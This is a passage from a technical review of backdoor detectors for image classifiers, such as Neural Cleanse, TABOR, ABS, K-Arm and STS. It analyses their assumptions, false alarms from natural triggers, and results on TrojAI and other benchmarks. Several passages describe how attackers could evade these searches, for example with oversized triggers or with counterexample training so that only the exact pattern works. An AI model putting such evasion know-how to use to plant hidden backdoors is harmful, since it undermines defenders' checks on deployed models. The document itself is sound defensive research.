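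Lin and colleagues also suggest that more opaque triggers are harder for Neural Cleanse to detect, since the index falls from 70 to 30. The evidence for this is weak because the index varies greatly between runs. In another experiment in the paper, it was 26 at opacity 0.5, peaked at 80 at 0.7 and fell to 22 at 1.0. All these values are far above 2, so the verdict would be the same each time.

To compare configurations fairly, testers need to hold attack success roughly equal. Adjusting the poisoning rate for each trigger would also change the training, so it is probably better to train extra networks and compare those with similar success rates. Testers should also try stronger versions of the trigger, because the planted version can make a backdoor look much weaker than it is. Lin and colleagues' network, trained with a square trigger at an opacity of 0.4, responded to 67.7% of images with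 that trigger, but to 96.5% when they made the square fully opaque.

Even when attack success changes, a tester can estimate how much of a drop in detection that change explains. Lin and colleagues tested Scale-Up, which multiplies an image's pixel values and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Lowering the trigger's opacity from 1 to 0.7 on the test images reduced attack success from 99.7% to 91.6%, and Scale-Up's AUC for telling stamped images from clean ones fell from 0.96 to 0.62. If detection had fallen to chance only on the additional 8% of images where the attack failed, the AUC would have been about 0.92·0.96 + 0.08·0.5 = 0.92. Most of the drop therefore came from images on which the backdoor still worked.

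## Searching for the smallest trigger that flips a class

If adding a white square of 16 pixels makes a classifier assign every image to one class, a defender can move any image into that class by changing 16 pixels. Moving the same images into another class usually requires changing many more pixels. Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, detects backdoors by measuring this difference.

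### One search per class

For each class t, the defender takes clean images x and searches for the mask m and pattern p that minimise

Σ L(f((1 − m)·x + m·p), t) + λ·‖m‖₁

The first term is small when the network assigns the stamped images to t. The second contains the sum of the mask's entries, called its L1 norm, which grows as the mask covers more pixels or covers them more strongly. Attackers mostly use masks of zeros and ones, but the search also allows values in between so that gradient descent can change the mask in small steps.

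The weight λ sets how heavily the search penalizes each pixel in the mask. If λ is too high, the mask shrinks until the images return to their own classes, and if it is too low, the mask keeps pixels it doesn't need. The right value differs between classes, so the program adjusts λ during the search to keep more than 99% of the images in class t. Because all the masks meet this same threshold, their sizes are comparable.

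The defender ends up with one norm per class and calculates the anomaly index of each:

index = |norm − median| / (1.4826 · MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median of the norms' distances from their own median. The factor 1.4826 makes it match the standard deviation if the norms are normally distributed. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its norm is below the median and its index is above 2.

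Suppose a network has ten classes with norms of 16, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120. The median is 97.5. The distances from it, sorted by size, are 2.5, 2.5, 7.5, 7.5, 12.5, 12.5, 17.5, 17.5, 22.5 and 81.5, so the MAD is 12.5, or 18.5 after scaling. The class with a norm of 16 has an index of 81.5/18.5 = 4.4, so Neural Cleanse flags it as the target. The next smallest class, at 80, has an index of only 0.9.

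If the index used the mean and standard deviation, the target would be only 2.7 standard deviations from the mean, because its extreme value inflates the standard deviation. The median and MAD avoid this, but the index still depends on how widely the clean classes' norms are spread. If those nine norms were spread twice as widely around the same median, the target's index would fall from 4.4 to 2.2, even though the backdoor hadn't changed.

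Wang and colleagues also built a faster version for networks with many classes. It stops every search early, then completes the search only for the 100 classes with the smallest masks and for another 100 random classes, to estimate the spread of mask sizes. On YouTube Face, this cut the time from 5.2 to 1.3 hours and barely changed the target's anomaly index (from 3.91 to 3.92).

### Four assumptions about the attacker

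The search detects a backdoor only if the trigger is small. In the ten-class example, the cut-off is 97.5 − 2·18.5 = 60.5, so a target class that needs a mask of 62 has an index of 1.9 and passes as clean. Wang and colleagues reached this limit when they enlarged the white square on their traffic signs beyond 14×14 pixels.

The search must find one mask and one pattern that work on all images. When the trigger moves or changes colour from image to image, the search can succeed only if some fixed version of the trigger works on every image. A backdoor that responds to the same square in any of several places is less of a problem, since the search needs to find only one of those places.

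The 99% rule also requires the trigger to work on nearly every source class. In a network with ten equally common classes, the trigger of a one-to-one backdoor flips the images of only one of the nine other classes, or 11% of the images in the search. The mask has to flip almost all of the remaining 89% by some other means, so it will probably be about as large as the mask of a clean class. To address this, Wang and colleagues proposed searching every source–target pair separately, which they tried on one MNIST network.

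Finally, the method needs few target classes, because the median and MAD are supposed to describe clean classes. The total number of classes also matters. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* that the index of a two-class network is always 0.67.

### The original results

Wang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on six backdoored networks. They trained four on MNIST, GTSRB, YouTube Face and the celebrity photograph dataset PubFig, using a white square covering about 1% of the image as the trigger. The other two were face recognition networks from the inventors of the Trojan Attack, a method that designs the trigger to excite particular neurons. Those triggers, a square and a watermark, covered 7% of the image.

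All six backdoored networks had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. However, the two Trojan Attack networks share one clean counterpart, so there were only five clean networks. With no false alarms among five, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 52%.

The table compares the planted triggers with the recovered ones. The last column gives the overlap between the 1% of neurons that matter most to each trigger, calculated as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

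| Network | Norm of planted mask | Norm of recovered mask | Overlap of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 12.0 | 0.81 |
| GTSRB | 16 | 14.7 | 0.89 |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.8 | 0.58 |
| PubFig | 576 | 171.1 | 0.78 |
| Trojan Square | 3,481 | 311.2 | 0.10 |
| Trojan Watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 | 0.12 |

Every recovered trigger was smaller than the planted one, yet each flipped the class of more than 97.5% of images. The size penalty removes pixels that aren't needed to flip the class. In the first four networks, the recovered trigger appeared in the same place as the planted one. In the two Trojan Attack networks, it appeared elsewhere and was 6 to 11 times smaller.

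The mismatch did not hurt detection, but it made removing neurons a less effective repair. When the researchers removed the 30% of neurons in Trojan Square that the recovered trigger activated most, that trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the planted trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. Retraining the network on correctly labelled images containing the recovered trigger worked much better, cutting the planted trigger's success rate to 3.7%.

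Neural Cleanse also flagged classes that weren't targets: 23 in the YouTube Face network and one in Trojan Square. Wang and colleagues don't consider this a practical problem. They argue that the warning is useful because these classes are easier to attack than the rest, and that repairing them as well lowered accuracy by less than 1%. Chance is a simpler explanation for the 23 classes, which make up 1.8% of the 1,282 clean classes in that network, less than the 2.3% expected under a bell curve. The result for the clean YouTube Face network is more surprising, because none of its 1,283 classes crossed the threshold.

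### Small triggers that nobody planted

Neural Cleanse also needs the clean classes to have large masks, but training without a planted backdoor doesn't guarantee that. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched for natural backdoors in ordinary networks they had downloaded. In a clean VGG16 network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they found a patch of about 22×22 pixels that made the network assign 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images to one class. The patch covered 0.9% of the image, about the same share as the white squares in the original Neural Cleanse tests.

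This network was typical. On 20 clean CIFAR-10 networks, the best patch worked on 76% to 96% of the test images, with an average of 88%. Tao and colleagues attribute this mainly to the training data. They optimised triggers on three networks at once and tested them on five others with different architectures, where most still worked more than 70% of the time. The networks shared training data but not an architecture, which is good evidence that the cause is something they all learned from the data.

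Neural Cleanse compares the classes of a network with one another, so a natural backdoor doesn't always raise an alarm. If every class has a small natural trigger, none of them stands out. A false alarm can occur when one class of a clean network has a much smaller natural trigger than the rest. Neural Cleanse can also miss a planted backdoor if the clean classes have small natural triggers, because these lower the median trigger size and bring it closer to the size of the planted trigger.

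The success rate of a recovered trigger doesn't distinguish backdoored networks from clean ones. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) ran Neural Cleanse on clean and backdoored versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and got triggers that worked on over 99% of images in both. The 99% rule more or less guarantees this. *CLIP-Inspector* concludes that Neural Cleanse can't distinguish the models, but this is a stronger conclusion than its own figures suggest. The average mask norm it reports was 9,875 for clean models and between 574 and 4,896 for models with four kinds of backdoor.

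*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a false alarm. A clean network from the second round of TrojAI classified artificial traffic signs, and two of its classes were blue octagons that differed only in a small symbol at the centre. The smallest patch that turned one class into the other looked like that symbol. It was as small as a planted trigger, so Neural Cleanse reported a backdoor. So did ABS, a scanner that first looks for suspicious neurons and then inverts a trigger for each.

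Such cases were common. ABS wrongly flagged 218 of the 552 clean networks in that round when recovered triggers were limited to 900 pixels. The planted polygons had up to 3,200 pixels, and ABS flagged more than 400 clean networks when Liu and colleagues raised the limit to that size. A defender who widens the search to catch larger triggers therefore gets more false alarms. Having few clean images also leads to more false alarms, because it is easier to find a patch that happens to work on all of them. In the fourth round, where the testers supplied only 2 to 5 images instead of 10 to 20, ABS flagged 355 of 504 clean networks.

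Liu and colleagues reduce false alarms by checking whether a recovered trigger consists of the features that normally separate two classes. Their method finds the smallest set of internal features that swaps the predictions when exchanged between images of the two classes. It then finds the corresponding set for images with and without the recovered trigger. If the two sets largely overlap, the method dismisses the trigger as natural. This cut the false alarms in the second round from 218 to 19, but it also dismissed some real backdoors, reducing the number of polygon backdoors that ABS found from 254 to 198 out of 276.

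### How much natural backdoors distorted TrojAI's results

Reese and colleagues looked for clean models that the best detectors from at least half of the teams had misjudged. In most rounds, which also covered text models, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models. In the second round they were only 2 of 72, far fewer than ABS's false alarms would suggest. The teams had presumably learned to filter out natural triggers by then, since ABS with Liu and colleagues' check topped that round's leaderboard.

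It isn't clear which clean networks are most likely to be misjudged as backdoored. In the fourth round, the misjudged networks tended to have had stronger adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it. But the testers had introduced this training in the third round to suppress natural triggers, and Liu and colleagues found that ABS raised fewer false alarms in that round than in the second. The fourth-round result is based on six misjudged networks, and Reese and colleagues warn that it doesn't establish a cause.

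The testers also attacked the eleventh-round networks by optimising patches of several sizes on 256×256-pixel pictures of traffic signs, placing them either on the sign or in the background. Background patches of 48×48 pixels, 3.5% of the image, nearly always worked, whether or not the network had a backdoor. Those of 16×16 pixels, 0.4% of the image, typically worked less than 20% of the time. Small patches on the sign were the closest match to the planted polygons. Excluding patches that reproduced a planted trigger, none of these worked more than 80% of the time, while planted triggers almost always worked.

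Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities did not distort the programme's metrics. That is plausible for the eleventh round, but it is the wrong round to generalise from, because at least half of the teams had misjudged only 1 of its 108 clean models. Each attack also started from a randomly chosen source class. A detector that searches all the classes for the smallest trigger would be more likely to find a network's weakest point, so the 80% ceiling may be too low.

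### Small triggers in deep networks

Neural Cleanse can miss a backdoor for reasons other than the trigger. Qiu and colleagues kept to the easy case, with one target class and a white square or triangle covering 3.5% of the image, and varied the network instead. They trained one clean and one backdoored network for each of four architectures on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB. The backdoors worked on more than 99% of images, so weak attacks can't explain the results.

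| Architecture | Layers | Parameters | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 19 | 39.0 million | both verdicts correct | flags both networks |
| ResNet101 | 101 | 42.5 million | passes both networks | flags both networks |
| Inceptionv4 | 150 | 41.2 million | passes both networks | passes both networks |
| ResNeXt152 | 152 | 33.2 million | passes both networks | passes both networks |

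Neural Cleanse distinguished the clean network from the backdoored one in only one of the eight pairs. It flagged three of the eight backdoored networks and two of the eight clean ones, which is hardly better than chance. The gap between the two indices also tended to shrink as the networks got deeper. Wang and colleagues could not have seen this trend, since none of their networks had more than 16 layers.

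The number of parameters doesn't explain the failures, because ResNeXt152 has fewer than VGG19. Depth is the more likely reason, but the architectures differ in other ways, and one network of each kind is very little evidence. In the deeper networks, the search recovered triggers that looked less like the planted shape and more like objects of the target class. Qiu and colleagues suggest that deeper networks extract more abstract features, which makes the inversion harder.

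*Isolate Trigger* describes the same thing in face recognition, where Neural Cleanse tends to reconstruct the target person's face instead of the trigger. It attributes this to the network being trained far more on faces than on the trigger, so that the search finds facial features first. Neither paper tested its explanation by changing only the depth or only the amount of training. Both explanations are consistent with the finding by Tao and colleagues and Liu and colleagues that, in clean networks, features of the target class can be an effective trigger on their own.

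Some forms of trigger inversion still work on deep networks. ABS found 254 of 276 polygon backdoors in TrojAI networks that spanned 22 architectures, including the 152-layer ResNet152 and the 201-layer DenseNet201, though this detection rate came with many false alarms.

ABS can miss a backdoor when fewer training images are poisoned, even if the trigger stays the same. Qiu and colleagues tested it on VGG16 and ResNet18 networks, using the same small triggers and varying the share of poisoned images. With 11% poisoned, the attack still worked more than 99% of the time, but ABS gave the networks scores close to those of clean ones and missed the backdoors. They suspect that lighter poisoning spreads the backdoor over many neurons, while ABS relies on a few neurons dominating it.

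Tests of unusual triggers therefore need a control. If Neural Cleanse misses a large or oddly shaped trigger in a ResNet101, the miss is weak evidence that the trigger's size or shape was the cause, unless Neural Cleanse also finds a small white square planted in a ResNet101 trained the same way.

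## Patch triggers of different size, shape and position

An attacker who expects defenders to look for a small white square in one corner can make the trigger bigger, change its shape or move it. Wang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse against all three changes and found that it worked well in most cases. In the same year, Guo and colleagues ran similar tests, partly on the same traffic signs, and found that Neural Cleanse mostly failed.

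### How large a trigger Neural Cleanse can find

Wang and colleagues trained backdoored traffic-sign networks with white square triggers from 4×4 pixels (1.6% of the image) to 16×16 (25%), and averaged the anomaly index over ten runs for each size. Neural Cleanse flagged the target class for triggers of up to 14×14 pixels (19%). The recovered mask grew with the trigger, and for triggers larger than 14×14 it was about as big as the masks of the clean classes. The largest detectable trigger covered 18% of the image on MNIST and 39% on YouTube Face.

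The limit depends on the clean classes. The planted trigger is a solution to the search, so a search that finds the smallest mask never returns one larger than the planted trigger. The cut-off for the mask's norm comes from the median and the MAD, which mostly reflect the clean classes as long as they are the majority. In the earlier example with ten classes, the cut-off was 60.5. If the mask for every clean class were twice as large, the cut-off would double to 121, and a 10×10 square that might have escaped detection before would be flagged.

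A detector can still find a trigger above the cut-off, because the network may respond to only part of it, as the PubFig network did with its large white square.

Wang and colleagues expect larger limits in classifiers with more classes, because pushing every image into one particular class then takes a larger change. Their figures only partly support this. GTSRB has four times as many classes as MNIST, yet their limits are almost the same (19% and 18%). YouTube Face has far more classes and a much higher limit, but its images and network also differ. The clean classes' masks, which the search measures anyway, are a better guide for a defender than the number of classes.

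Using triangle and checkerboard triggers on the traffic signs made no difference to detection, although Wang and colleagues give no anomaly indices for them. The method should behave this way in theory, because the size penalty is the same for sixteen pixels in a square, a line or a checkerboard, whichever corner they are in. Shape and position can affect detection only if they stop the search from finding the smallest mask.

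### How TABOR narrows the search

Guo and colleagues believe that the Neural Cleanse search often returns wrong results. They ran it on one clean and one backdoored traffic-sign network and examined these errors. Some masks were scattered or very large, and some covered the sign itself. Even when the search found the planted trigger, the mask often included extra pixels around it.

Their own detector, TABOR, adds four penalties to the search to rule out such answers. Below, p′ = (1 − m)·p is the colour in the pattern p outside the mask m. E is the sum of a vector's L1 and L2 norms, and the λs are weights.

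- R₁ = λ₁·E(m) + λ₂·E(p′) penalises large masks and stray colour outside them.
- R₂ = λ₃·s(m) + λ₄·s(p′) penalises scattered masks. The function s adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels.
- R₃ = λ₅·L(f((1 − m)·x), y) is small if the network still recognises the true class y after TABOR blanks out the pixels under the mask. It pushes the mask off the sign.
- R₄ = λ₆·L(f(m·p), t) is small if the network outputs the target class t when it sees the trigger alone on a black background. It removes pixels that contribute nothing.

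For a mask of zeros and ones, the function s counts the borders between covered and uncovered pixels. A 4×4 square in the corner of the image has 8 such borders, four on each of its two inner sides, while sixteen isolated pixels have 64.

TABOR also replaces the L1 norm in the outlier test. It calculates this score for each class:

A = log(‖F‖₁ / d²) + log(s(F) / (d(d − 1))) − log a₁ − log a₂ − log a₃

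F contains a 1 for every pixel that the recovered trigger covers, and d is the side length of the image. The three accuracies measure how often stamped images are assigned to the target class (a₁), how often the network still recognises images with the covered part removed (a₂), and how often the important part of a stamped image is enough by itself (a₃). A planted trigger should have a low score. If all three accuracies are 1 and the image is 32×32 pixels, the 4×4 corner square scores −9.0 and the sixteen isolated pixels score −6.9 (with natural logarithms), though both have an L1 norm of 16. If the isolated pixels also hide the sign in half of the images, their score rises to −6.2. TABOR then identifies outliers using the median and MAD, as Neural Cleanse does.

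These changes replace one assumption about the trigger with several. TABOR relies on the trigger being compact and away from the main object. Guo and colleagues limit their work to geometric shapes and common symbols in the corners of images, reasoning that a patch in the middle would hide what a person needs to see. But an attacker who wants to put a sticker on a stop sign needs a trigger that works on the sign itself rather than in the corner of the photograph.

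### Twenty triggers on each of two datasets

Guo and colleagues planted a different trigger in each of 20 traffic-sign networks and 20 networks trained on 50 classes of ImageNet. They used squares in the top left and bottom right corners and Firefox logos in the other two, each in five sizes. They report that Neural Cleanse often missed the backdoor, once identified the wrong trigger, and flagged a clean network as backdoored. They also report that TABOR found the planted backdoor every time, although it usually flagged some clean classes too.

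The table gives the precision and recall of some of the recovered masks.

| Dataset | Trigger and corner | Size | Neural Cleanse: precision / recall | TABOR: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | square, top left | 6×6 | 0.45 / 0.61 | 1.00 / 0.43 |
| GTSRB | square, top left | 14×14 | 0.56 / 0.28 | 0.82 / 0.98 |
| GTSRB | square, bottom right | 6×6 | 0.19 / 0.75 | 0.87 / 0.97 |
| GTSRB | square, bottom right | 14×14 | 0.81 / 0.57 | 0.98 / 0.54 |
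| GTSRB | logo, top right | 8×8 | 0.45 / 0.73 | 1.00 / 0.29 |
| GTSRB | logo, bottom left | 6×6 | 0.05 / 0.21 | 0.95 / 0.36 |
| ImageNet | square, top left | 20×20 | 1.00 / 0.07 | 0.85 / 0.45 |
| ImageNet | square, bottom right | 100×100 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.91 / 0.44 |
| ImageNet | logo, bottom left | 20×20 | 1.00 / 0.14 | 0.05 / 0.01 |

TABOR's masks had the higher F1 for 18 of the 20 triggers on GTSRB and 19 of the 20 on ImageNet. (The paper prints an F1 of 0.616 for Neural Cleanse on one ImageNet square, but its precision and recall give 0.06.)

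Averaged over the GTSRB networks, Neural Cleanse had an F1 of 0.52 for square triggers and 0.37 for logos, and TABOR had 0.77 and 0.50. This gap is more likely due to shape than position, although position can't be ruled out because each shape appeared in only two corners. Neural Cleanse had similar averages for the same shape in both of its corners: 0.51 and 0.54 for squares, and 0.39 and 0.35 for logos. F1 did not consistently rise or fall with trigger size. Neural Cleanse did worst on the smallest triggers, averaging 0.29 at 6×6 pixels, 0.55 at 8×8 and 0.43 at 14×14.

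### Why the two papers disagree

The two teams' findings conflict directly. Five of Guo and colleagues' traffic-sign triggers were white squares of 6×6 to 14×14 pixels in the bottom right corner, the range in which Wang and colleagues had found the backdoor. Both teams used networks with six convolutional layers.

For the 6×6 square at the bottom right, the published recall of 0.75 means that the recovered mask covered 27 of the 36 trigger pixels. Those 27 made up 19% of the mask, so the whole mask had about 145 pixels. The planted square is a solution with 36 pixels, so part of the failure was that the search stopped at a mask about four times as large as necessary. (The mask's norm may have been lower, because the figures seem to count whole pixels, which would include faint ones.) Across the ten white squares, the recovered masks had between 49 and 145 pixels, although the planted squares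 had between 36 and 196. In Wang and colleagues' main tests, every recovered mask was smaller than the planted one.

On ImageNet, by contrast, the search returned a mask of about 27 pixels for the 20×20 square in the top left corner, all of them inside the trigger. For the other black squares whose mask size can be calculated from the table, the mask had at most about 410 of the image's 50,176 pixels. Low recall isn't a problem for detection here, since a tiny mask ought to make the target class stand out. If Neural Cleanse still missed these backdoors, the clean classes probably had tiny masks too. That would fit the small natural backdoor that Tao, Wang and colleagues found in a clean ImageNet network with the same architecture, VGG16.

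Guo and colleagues argue instead that changing the trigger's size, shape or position changes how many other solutions the search can find. That may be true, but their experiment can't establish it, because they trained only one network per trigger and did not start from a standard trigger on which their copy of Neural Cleanse worked reliably. Elsewhere in the paper, Neural Cleanse correctly detected an 8×8 square in a deeper traffic-sign network and a 40×40 logo in a ResNet. Varying its size penalty hardly changed the result on another network, so a badly chosen penalty isn't an obvious explanation either.

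In *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks*, Harikumar, Le and colleagues (2020) ran Neural Cleanse on 50 backdoored and 50 clean networks for each of two datasets, with square triggers of 2×2 to 8×8 pixels. Their results help separate missed backdoors from false alarms. The table shows the range of the anomaly index, which should be above 2 only for backdoored networks.

| Dataset | Backdoored networks | Clean networks | F1 |
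|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 11.6 to 71.1 | 0.7 to 23.3 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 23.0 to 244.9 | 0.7 to 2.6 | 0.96 |

Neural Cleanse flagged every backdoored network, so false alarms alone must explain its F1 of 0.68 on the traffic-sign networks. That score corresponds to false alarms on 47 of the 50 clean networks, compared with 4 on CIFAR-10. With 43 classes, chance alone can cause many false alarms, but it wouldn't produce an anomaly index of 23. These small networks, with only two convolutional layers, probably had some classes that were easy to reach even without a backdoor.

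Two of the three teams found that Neural Cleanse rarely misses a small square, and two of the three found that it flags clean traffic-sign networks as backdoored. Wang and colleagues didn't see these false alarms, but they tested only one clean traffic-sign network. It remains unclear why Neural Cleanse missed backdoors in Guo and colleagues' tests. Those results are good evidence that its search can fail on an ordinary patch, but much weaker evidence that the patch's size, shape or position makes it fail.

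### Triggers that work anywhere in the image

Harikumar and colleagues trained their networks so that the trigger worked anywhere in the image. An attacker using a physical sticker as the trigger would want this, because they can't place it at an exact pixel position in someone else's camera image.

Neural Cleanse can detect a movable trigger even though it searches for one fixed mask, because the search needs to find only one position that works. A 4×4 square fits into a 32×32 image in 29·29 = 841 positions, and each gives the search a valid 16-pixel mask. The anomaly index was at least 11.6 in all the backdoored networks, which is consistent with this explanation. The search can't recover the attacker's range of positions, because it returns only one.

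A trigger that works only at a certain spot on the object is harder to detect. If the object is in a different place in each photograph, no fixed mask covers the right spot every time. Some of the polygon triggers in TrojAI depended on position in this way. Movable triggers with a separate target for every class are also harder to detect, because they leave no clean classes to compare against.

Harikumar and colleagues' own detector, the Scalable Trojan Scanner or STS, doesn't search class by class. It looks for a trigger that makes the network's outputs for all images alike, whatever class they end up in:

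Σ ‖f(x′ⱼ) − f(x′ₖ)‖₂ + λ·‖α‖₁

The sum runs over all pairs of stamped images, and α is the opacity of each trigger pixel. STS needs only one search, however many classes there are, and it works with unlabeled images. On the traffic signs, STS took about 2 hours to check ten networks, while Neural Cleanse took more than 9 hours.

STS then stamps the recovered trigger on the images and calculates the entropy of the predicted classes, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of images that go to class i. If all images go to one class, the entropy is 0. If they spread evenly over C classes, it is log₂ C. The threshold follows from an assumption about how well the attack works. If the trigger fails on at most a share δ of the images, the entropy is highest when the failures spread evenly over the other classes, which gives

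−(1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ) − δ log₂(δ / (C − 1))

With δ = 1%, STS's entropy threshold is 0.135 for the 43 traffic signs and 0.113 for CIFAR-10. Every backdoored network scored 0.011 or less and every clean one at least 2.55, so STS classified them all correctly. The average entropy on the traffic signs rose only from 0.003 for opaque 2×2 triggers to 0.005 for 8×8 ones.

Unlike an outlier test, this threshold doesn't depend on the sizes of other masks. It also wouldn't flag fairly strong natural backdoors. A natural trigger that sends 96% of CIFAR-10 images to one class, with the rest spread evenly, has an entropy of 0.37, well above the threshold. The perfect result is less impressive than it looks, because the CIFAR-10 networks classified only about 67% of clean images correctly, far below a normal classifier, and Harikumar and colleagues tried no trigger larger than 8×8. The method also needs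 the backdoor to have a single target class, because an all-to-all backdoor makes the outputs for different classes differ.

Harikumar and colleagues used STS to show that a movable backdoor has several distinct triggers. They ran the search from 50 starting points on each of ten traffic-sign networks with 2×2 triggers. The recovered patches usually fell into four to six groups, all about equally effective, and only some resembled the planted patch. They call the closest match in each network almost identical to the original, but this overstates the similarity. Even the best of the 50 attempts typically had a colour error of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 43 of 255 brightness levels.

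### Several triggers for one class

Neural Cleanse returns one mask per class, so its output doesn't show how many triggers a target class has. Wang and colleagues tested it on the traffic-sign network that responded to the same white square in nine positions, and a single run found only one of the squares. They then retrained the network to ignore the recovered square and ran the detector again. After three rounds, each of the nine squares worked on fewer than 5% of images. The same procedure cut the success rates to below 1% on MNIST, 5% on YouTube Face and 4% on PubFig.

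Three rounds can recover at most three squares, so retraining against one square must have weakened others. The squares looked the same, so the network probably recognised them partly by shared features. An attacker could avoid this by planting triggers that share few features.

Guo and colleagues planted two different triggers for one class. Neural Cleanse and TABOR both identified the right class, but each recovered only one of the triggers. After the researchers retrained the networks against that trigger, TABOR found the second one in the traffic-sign network but not in the ImageNet network, and Neural Cleanse found it in neither. TABOR's success on the traffic-sign network suggests that the second trigger was still there when Neural Cleanse missed it, so it is risky to stop once a detector finds no more triggers.

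### Searches with a fixed size limit

Some later detectors don't compare triggers across classes. ABS raises each neuron's activation on clean images, and if the predictions shift to one class, it searches for a trigger that activates that neuron. It reports a backdoor if a trigger within a set size limit changes the predictions for enough images. The trigger must fit within this limit, but it doesn't have to be unusually small compared with those of other classes.

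ABS can pick the wrong neurons. In one TrojAI network, it searched for triggers using only the ten top-ranked neurons, but the neuron that carried the backdoor ranked 134th. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to argue against fixing the candidates early. The fast version of Neural Cleanse has the same weakness. In another TrojAI network, with 14 classes, the target's mask was still larger than most others after ten steps, so a scanner that kept only the five classes with the smallest masks would have discarded the target.

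Shen and colleagues' detector, K-Arm, keeps all plausible candidates in play. For N classes it starts with N searches for all-to-one triggers and N(N − 1) for one-to-one triggers, or N² in total, which is 529 for 23 classes. A quick check of the network's scores on clean images can first discard unpromising ones. After two rounds on every remaining candidate, K-Arm repeatedly chooses one to continue. In 30% of cases it chooses at random, and otherwise it takes the candidate with the highest value of

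(first mask size − current mask size) / time spent + 100,000 / current mask size

The paper prints the subtraction in reverse order, which would reward masks for not shrinking, but its explanation makes the intended order clear. The first term favours masks that shrink quickly and matters most at the start, while the second favours masks that are already small. A clean class often gets a fairly small mask early but then stops improving, and the real target can then overtake it.

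At the end, K-Arm compares the smallest mask with a fixed limit, which is 300 for TrojAI. It also runs each one-to-one search in reverse. A planted backdoor usually works in only one direction, but if two signs look alike, a small patch turns either into the other.

The table shows the AUC of each method on 3,231 TrojAI networks, which were either clean or had polygon triggers.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
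|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.73 | too slow | too slow | too slow |
| Neural Cleanse, fast version | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| ABS | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| TABOR | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| K-Arm | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| K-Arm with the check in both directions | not run | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

TABOR did better than Neural Cleanse in the first round but performed close to chance from the second round on. Shen and colleagues attribute this to a huge number of false alarms. The TrojAI polygons could also lie on the sign itself, an area that TABOR's third penalty steers its search away from.

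The ABS figures deserve some caution. If ABS's yes-or-no verdicts are treated as scores, Liu and colleagues' second-round results correspond to an AUC of 0.76 rather than 0.57. A detector's settings can evidently matter as much as the choice of detector, and researchers have little reason to tune a competitor's method as carefully as their own.

Shen and colleagues pool polygons of all sizes, so their main results don't show how detection changes with size. TrojAI's polygons had up to 3,200 pixels in the second round, more than ten times K-Arm's fixed limit of 300, so K-Arm can find the larger ones only because a much smaller patch also activates the backdoor. Shen and colleagues place large triggers outside the method's scope. Even for TrojAI's patches, in samples of 100 backdoored networks from each TrojAI round, the target class had the smallest mask in only 60% to 70% of networks after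 the first two rounds of optimisation. This rose to about 90% by the end, and more searching didn't help with the rest.

In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022) removed the mask from the trigger search and minimised the change to each pixel directly. With a mask, the change to a pixel is m·(p − x), where m is the mask value, p is the trigger's pixel value and x is the original pixel value, so the optimisation has to adjust two quantities that multiply each other. They report triggers with fewer changed pixels and higher success rates than those from earlier methods. According to the paper's supplement, their tests included TrojAI polygon triggers that worked on all classes, on one class or only in certain positions.

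Finding smaller triggers doesn't automatically improve detection, because a stronger search also finds smaller triggers for clean classes. Shen and colleagues say this is why K-Arm beat the exhaustive Neural Cleanse, which searched clean classes so thoroughly that it produced many small natural triggers. A stronger search therefore needs a better way to rule out natural triggers.

An attacker can also stop these searches from succeeding with a patch smaller than the planted trigger. Reese and colleagues describe backdoors trained with near-copies of the trigger as counterexamples, so that only the exact pattern works and a search that doesn't recover it misses the backdoor. They discuss this for object detectors, which locate things in a picture as well as naming them, but the same training should work for classifiers. An attacker would then only need a trigger larger than K-Arm's limit of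 300 to evade it.

### Eight patches in a 2026 test

*Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) tested eight patches in decentralised training, where many computers each train a network on their own data and exchange updated copies with their neighbours. An attacker who controls one computer can spread a backdoor through the copies it sends. In the paper's defence, ARGUS, each computer searches the copies it receives for a trigger. If it finds one that works, it compares its result with those of the sender's other neighbours. It rejects the copy only if enough of them recovered a trigger with a similar layout, so the decision doesn't depend on one class having an unusually small mask.

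The table shows how often each trigger still worked at the end of training, with 2 attackers among 16 computers. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters in 62 classes. Without a defence, the 3×3 corner square worked on about 79% of CIFAR-10 images.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 1×1, bottom right | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| 3×3, bottom right | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| 5×5, bottom right | 3.6% | 3.7% |
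| 3×3, top right | 6.0% | 0.1% |
| 1×1, top centre left | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| 3×3, centre | 10.3% | 0.5% |
| Two separate lines, 3×3 | 12.1% | 0.0% |
| 5×5 cross, centre | 13.1% | 0.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the trigger's position mattered more than its size. Poorer detection doesn't explain why the central cross had the highest figure, because ARGUS caught 99.3% of the malicious copies that carried it, compared with 82.8% for the 3×3 corner square. A central cross hides part of the object, so some images may have been assigned to the target class even without a backdoor. Biswas and colleagues could have checked this by testing a clean network on images stamped with the cross.

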